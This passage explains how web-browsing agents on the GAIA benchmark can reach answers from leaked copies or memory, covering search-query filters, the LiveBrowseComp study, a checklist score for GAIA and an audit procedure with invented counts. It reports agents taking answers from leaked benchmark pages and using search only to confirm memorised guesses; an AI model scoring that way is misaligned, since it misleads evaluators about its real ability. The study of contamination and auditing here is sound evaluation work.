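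Some developers try to prevent leaks instead. *MCP-Flow* (2025) describes a filter that removed words such as "GAIA" and "HuggingFace" from an agent's search queries. The filter makes it harder for an agent to look for the benchmark deliberately, but a search using the question's own words can still return a copy. Blocking pages that contain the question would prevent more leaks. Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of documents, which also prevents pages from changing.

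### Searching or remembering

Blocking leaked pages does not stop a model from answering from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) examines whether agents use the web to find answers or to confirm ones they have memorized.

The researchers first turned off all tools and gave six models questions from GAIA and three other benchmarks. A question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the models solved between 20.4% and 62.0% of the questions. Every model therefore solved at least a fifth of the GAIA questions without opening a source. Some of those answers may not have been memorised, since four attempts allow for some lucky guesses and a few GAIA questions need no source.

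With no tools, models solved an average of 26.1% of the questions in BrowseComp-Plus. When they could search the benchmark's documents, but every document supporting the right answer had been removed, they solved only 6.2%.

The researchers conclude that agents rely on search to confirm their own ideas and go astray when they find no confirmation. They think a good agent would have kept its plausible answer, which is debatable as a sourcing standard. An agent that drops an answer because it can't find support behaves properly if it then admits it doesn't know, but not if it adopts another unsupported answer. The accuracy figures don't separate these two outcomes.

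The traces provide more direct evidence. In the models examined, more than half of the search queries were based on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than on a retrieved page. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

The researchers wrote 335 new questions to make memory less useful. Each depends on at least one obscure fact, such as a minor software vulnerability, published within the 90 days before they built the benchmark. Other people checked each answer, looked for alternative answers and confirmed that older pages would not be enough to answer the question. The researchers dropped any question that one of three testers could solve within 30 minutes.

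The table shows average accuracy with search, in percent, for some of the 11 models they tested.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 |

Without tools, every model scored below 2% on LiveBrowseComp. People solved almost the same share of both benchmarks (30% of BrowseComp and 31% of LiveBrowseComp), so the LiveBrowseComp questions don't seem to be harder to research. The drop in the models' scores suggests that memory contributed a good deal to their BrowseComp results. The size of the drop varied between models. GLM 5.1 scored well above DeepSeek v3.2 on BrowseComp but below it on LiveBrowseComp.

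These results can't be used to correct GAIA scores, because the comparison used different questions. A right answer on LiveBrowseComp is unlikely to come from memory, but that will become more likely as newer models learn the facts it tests. An answer found by searching may also depend on a single unchecked page.

### How GAIA did on a checklist

Zhu and colleagues also wrote a checklist for judging benchmarks of this kind and applied it to ten of them, including GAIA.

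| Part of the checklist | Points for GAIA | Where it lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Does the marking reflect success? | 2 of 2 | – |
| Does success require the intended ability? | 6 of 10 | Tool versions, limits on web services, handling of failed services, no automatic solver |
| Does the report explain the results properly? | 7 of 13 | Leak prevention, plans for updates, statistical uncertainty, effect of known flaws, and others |

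GAIA earned full marks for scoring because it specifies the answer format and its answers are hard to guess. This doesn't show that a right answer has good sources. Zhu and colleagues mention that problem elsewhere, where they credit GAIA's acknowledgment that faulty reasoning can lead to a correct answer.

Some of the checklist's judgments about GAIA are doubtful. GAIA got a point for keeping answers away from agents, but an agent with web access can find copies of the public answers. It got another for having an environment that doesn't change, although many of its questions depend on live websites and OSWorld lost the same point for relying on them. Two other benchmarks got credit for preventing leaks because they keep a private test set, but GAIA did not, even though its withheld answers offer similar protection. The checklist is therefore more useful as a list of things to examine than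 as a grade.

### Measuring sourcing directly

Since the score can't separate well-sourced answers from lucky or leaked ones, someone has to read a sample of traces. Princeton offers traces for download with each of its GAIA results, but the official leaderboard doesn't require them. An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Draw random samples of right and wrong runs separately. A sample of right runs alone would miss careful work that the key marked wrong.
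2. List the claims that the answer depends on, and find the page and passage behind each one. Note any claim that the agent wrote down before it had opened a page containing it, and whether it confirmed the claim later.
3. Record which pages share an origin. If the question specifies a source, check that the agent used the right page and version. Otherwise, require the primary record or two independent sources for each claim that could change the answer.
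4. Search the trace for known copies of GAIA and for long passages of the question's text. If a page or snippet gave the agent the answer, count the run as unsupported, even if the agent later found a proper source. An address in a list of results deserves a closer look but isn't enough to reject the run.
5. Report the share of answers that were correct and the share that were both correct and adequately supported.

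Suppose an agent answers 132 of the 165 public questions correctly. An auditor reads 44 randomly chosen correct runs and all 33 incorrect ones. The counts in this example are invented.

| Finding | Right runs (44 read) | Wrong runs (33 read) |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate support | 28 | 6 |
| A relevant page, but too little checking | 8 | 15 |
| No page behind an essential claim | 5 | 12 |
| Answer came from a leaked copy | 3 | 0 |

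The agent answered correctly in 132 of 165 runs (80%). An auditor read 44 of the correct runs and found adequate support in 28 (64%). This suggests that about 51% of all runs (0.80 × 0.64) gave a correct and adequately supported answer. The true figure could easily be 9 points higher or lower because the auditor read only a third of the correct runs.

The auditor should recheck the six runs that were marked wrong despite adequate support. If the agent lost the point because of a comma or a faulty answer key, the auditor should list the case separately and leave the official score unchanged. Correcting only the marks that hurt the agent would bias the result, since other faulty keys may have helped it.

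The order in which two agents rank can depend on which of the two rates is used. Another agent with 74% of its answers correct and 66% both correct and adequately supported would score six points lower on GAIA, but it would still be the better choice for someone who has to rely on its sources.
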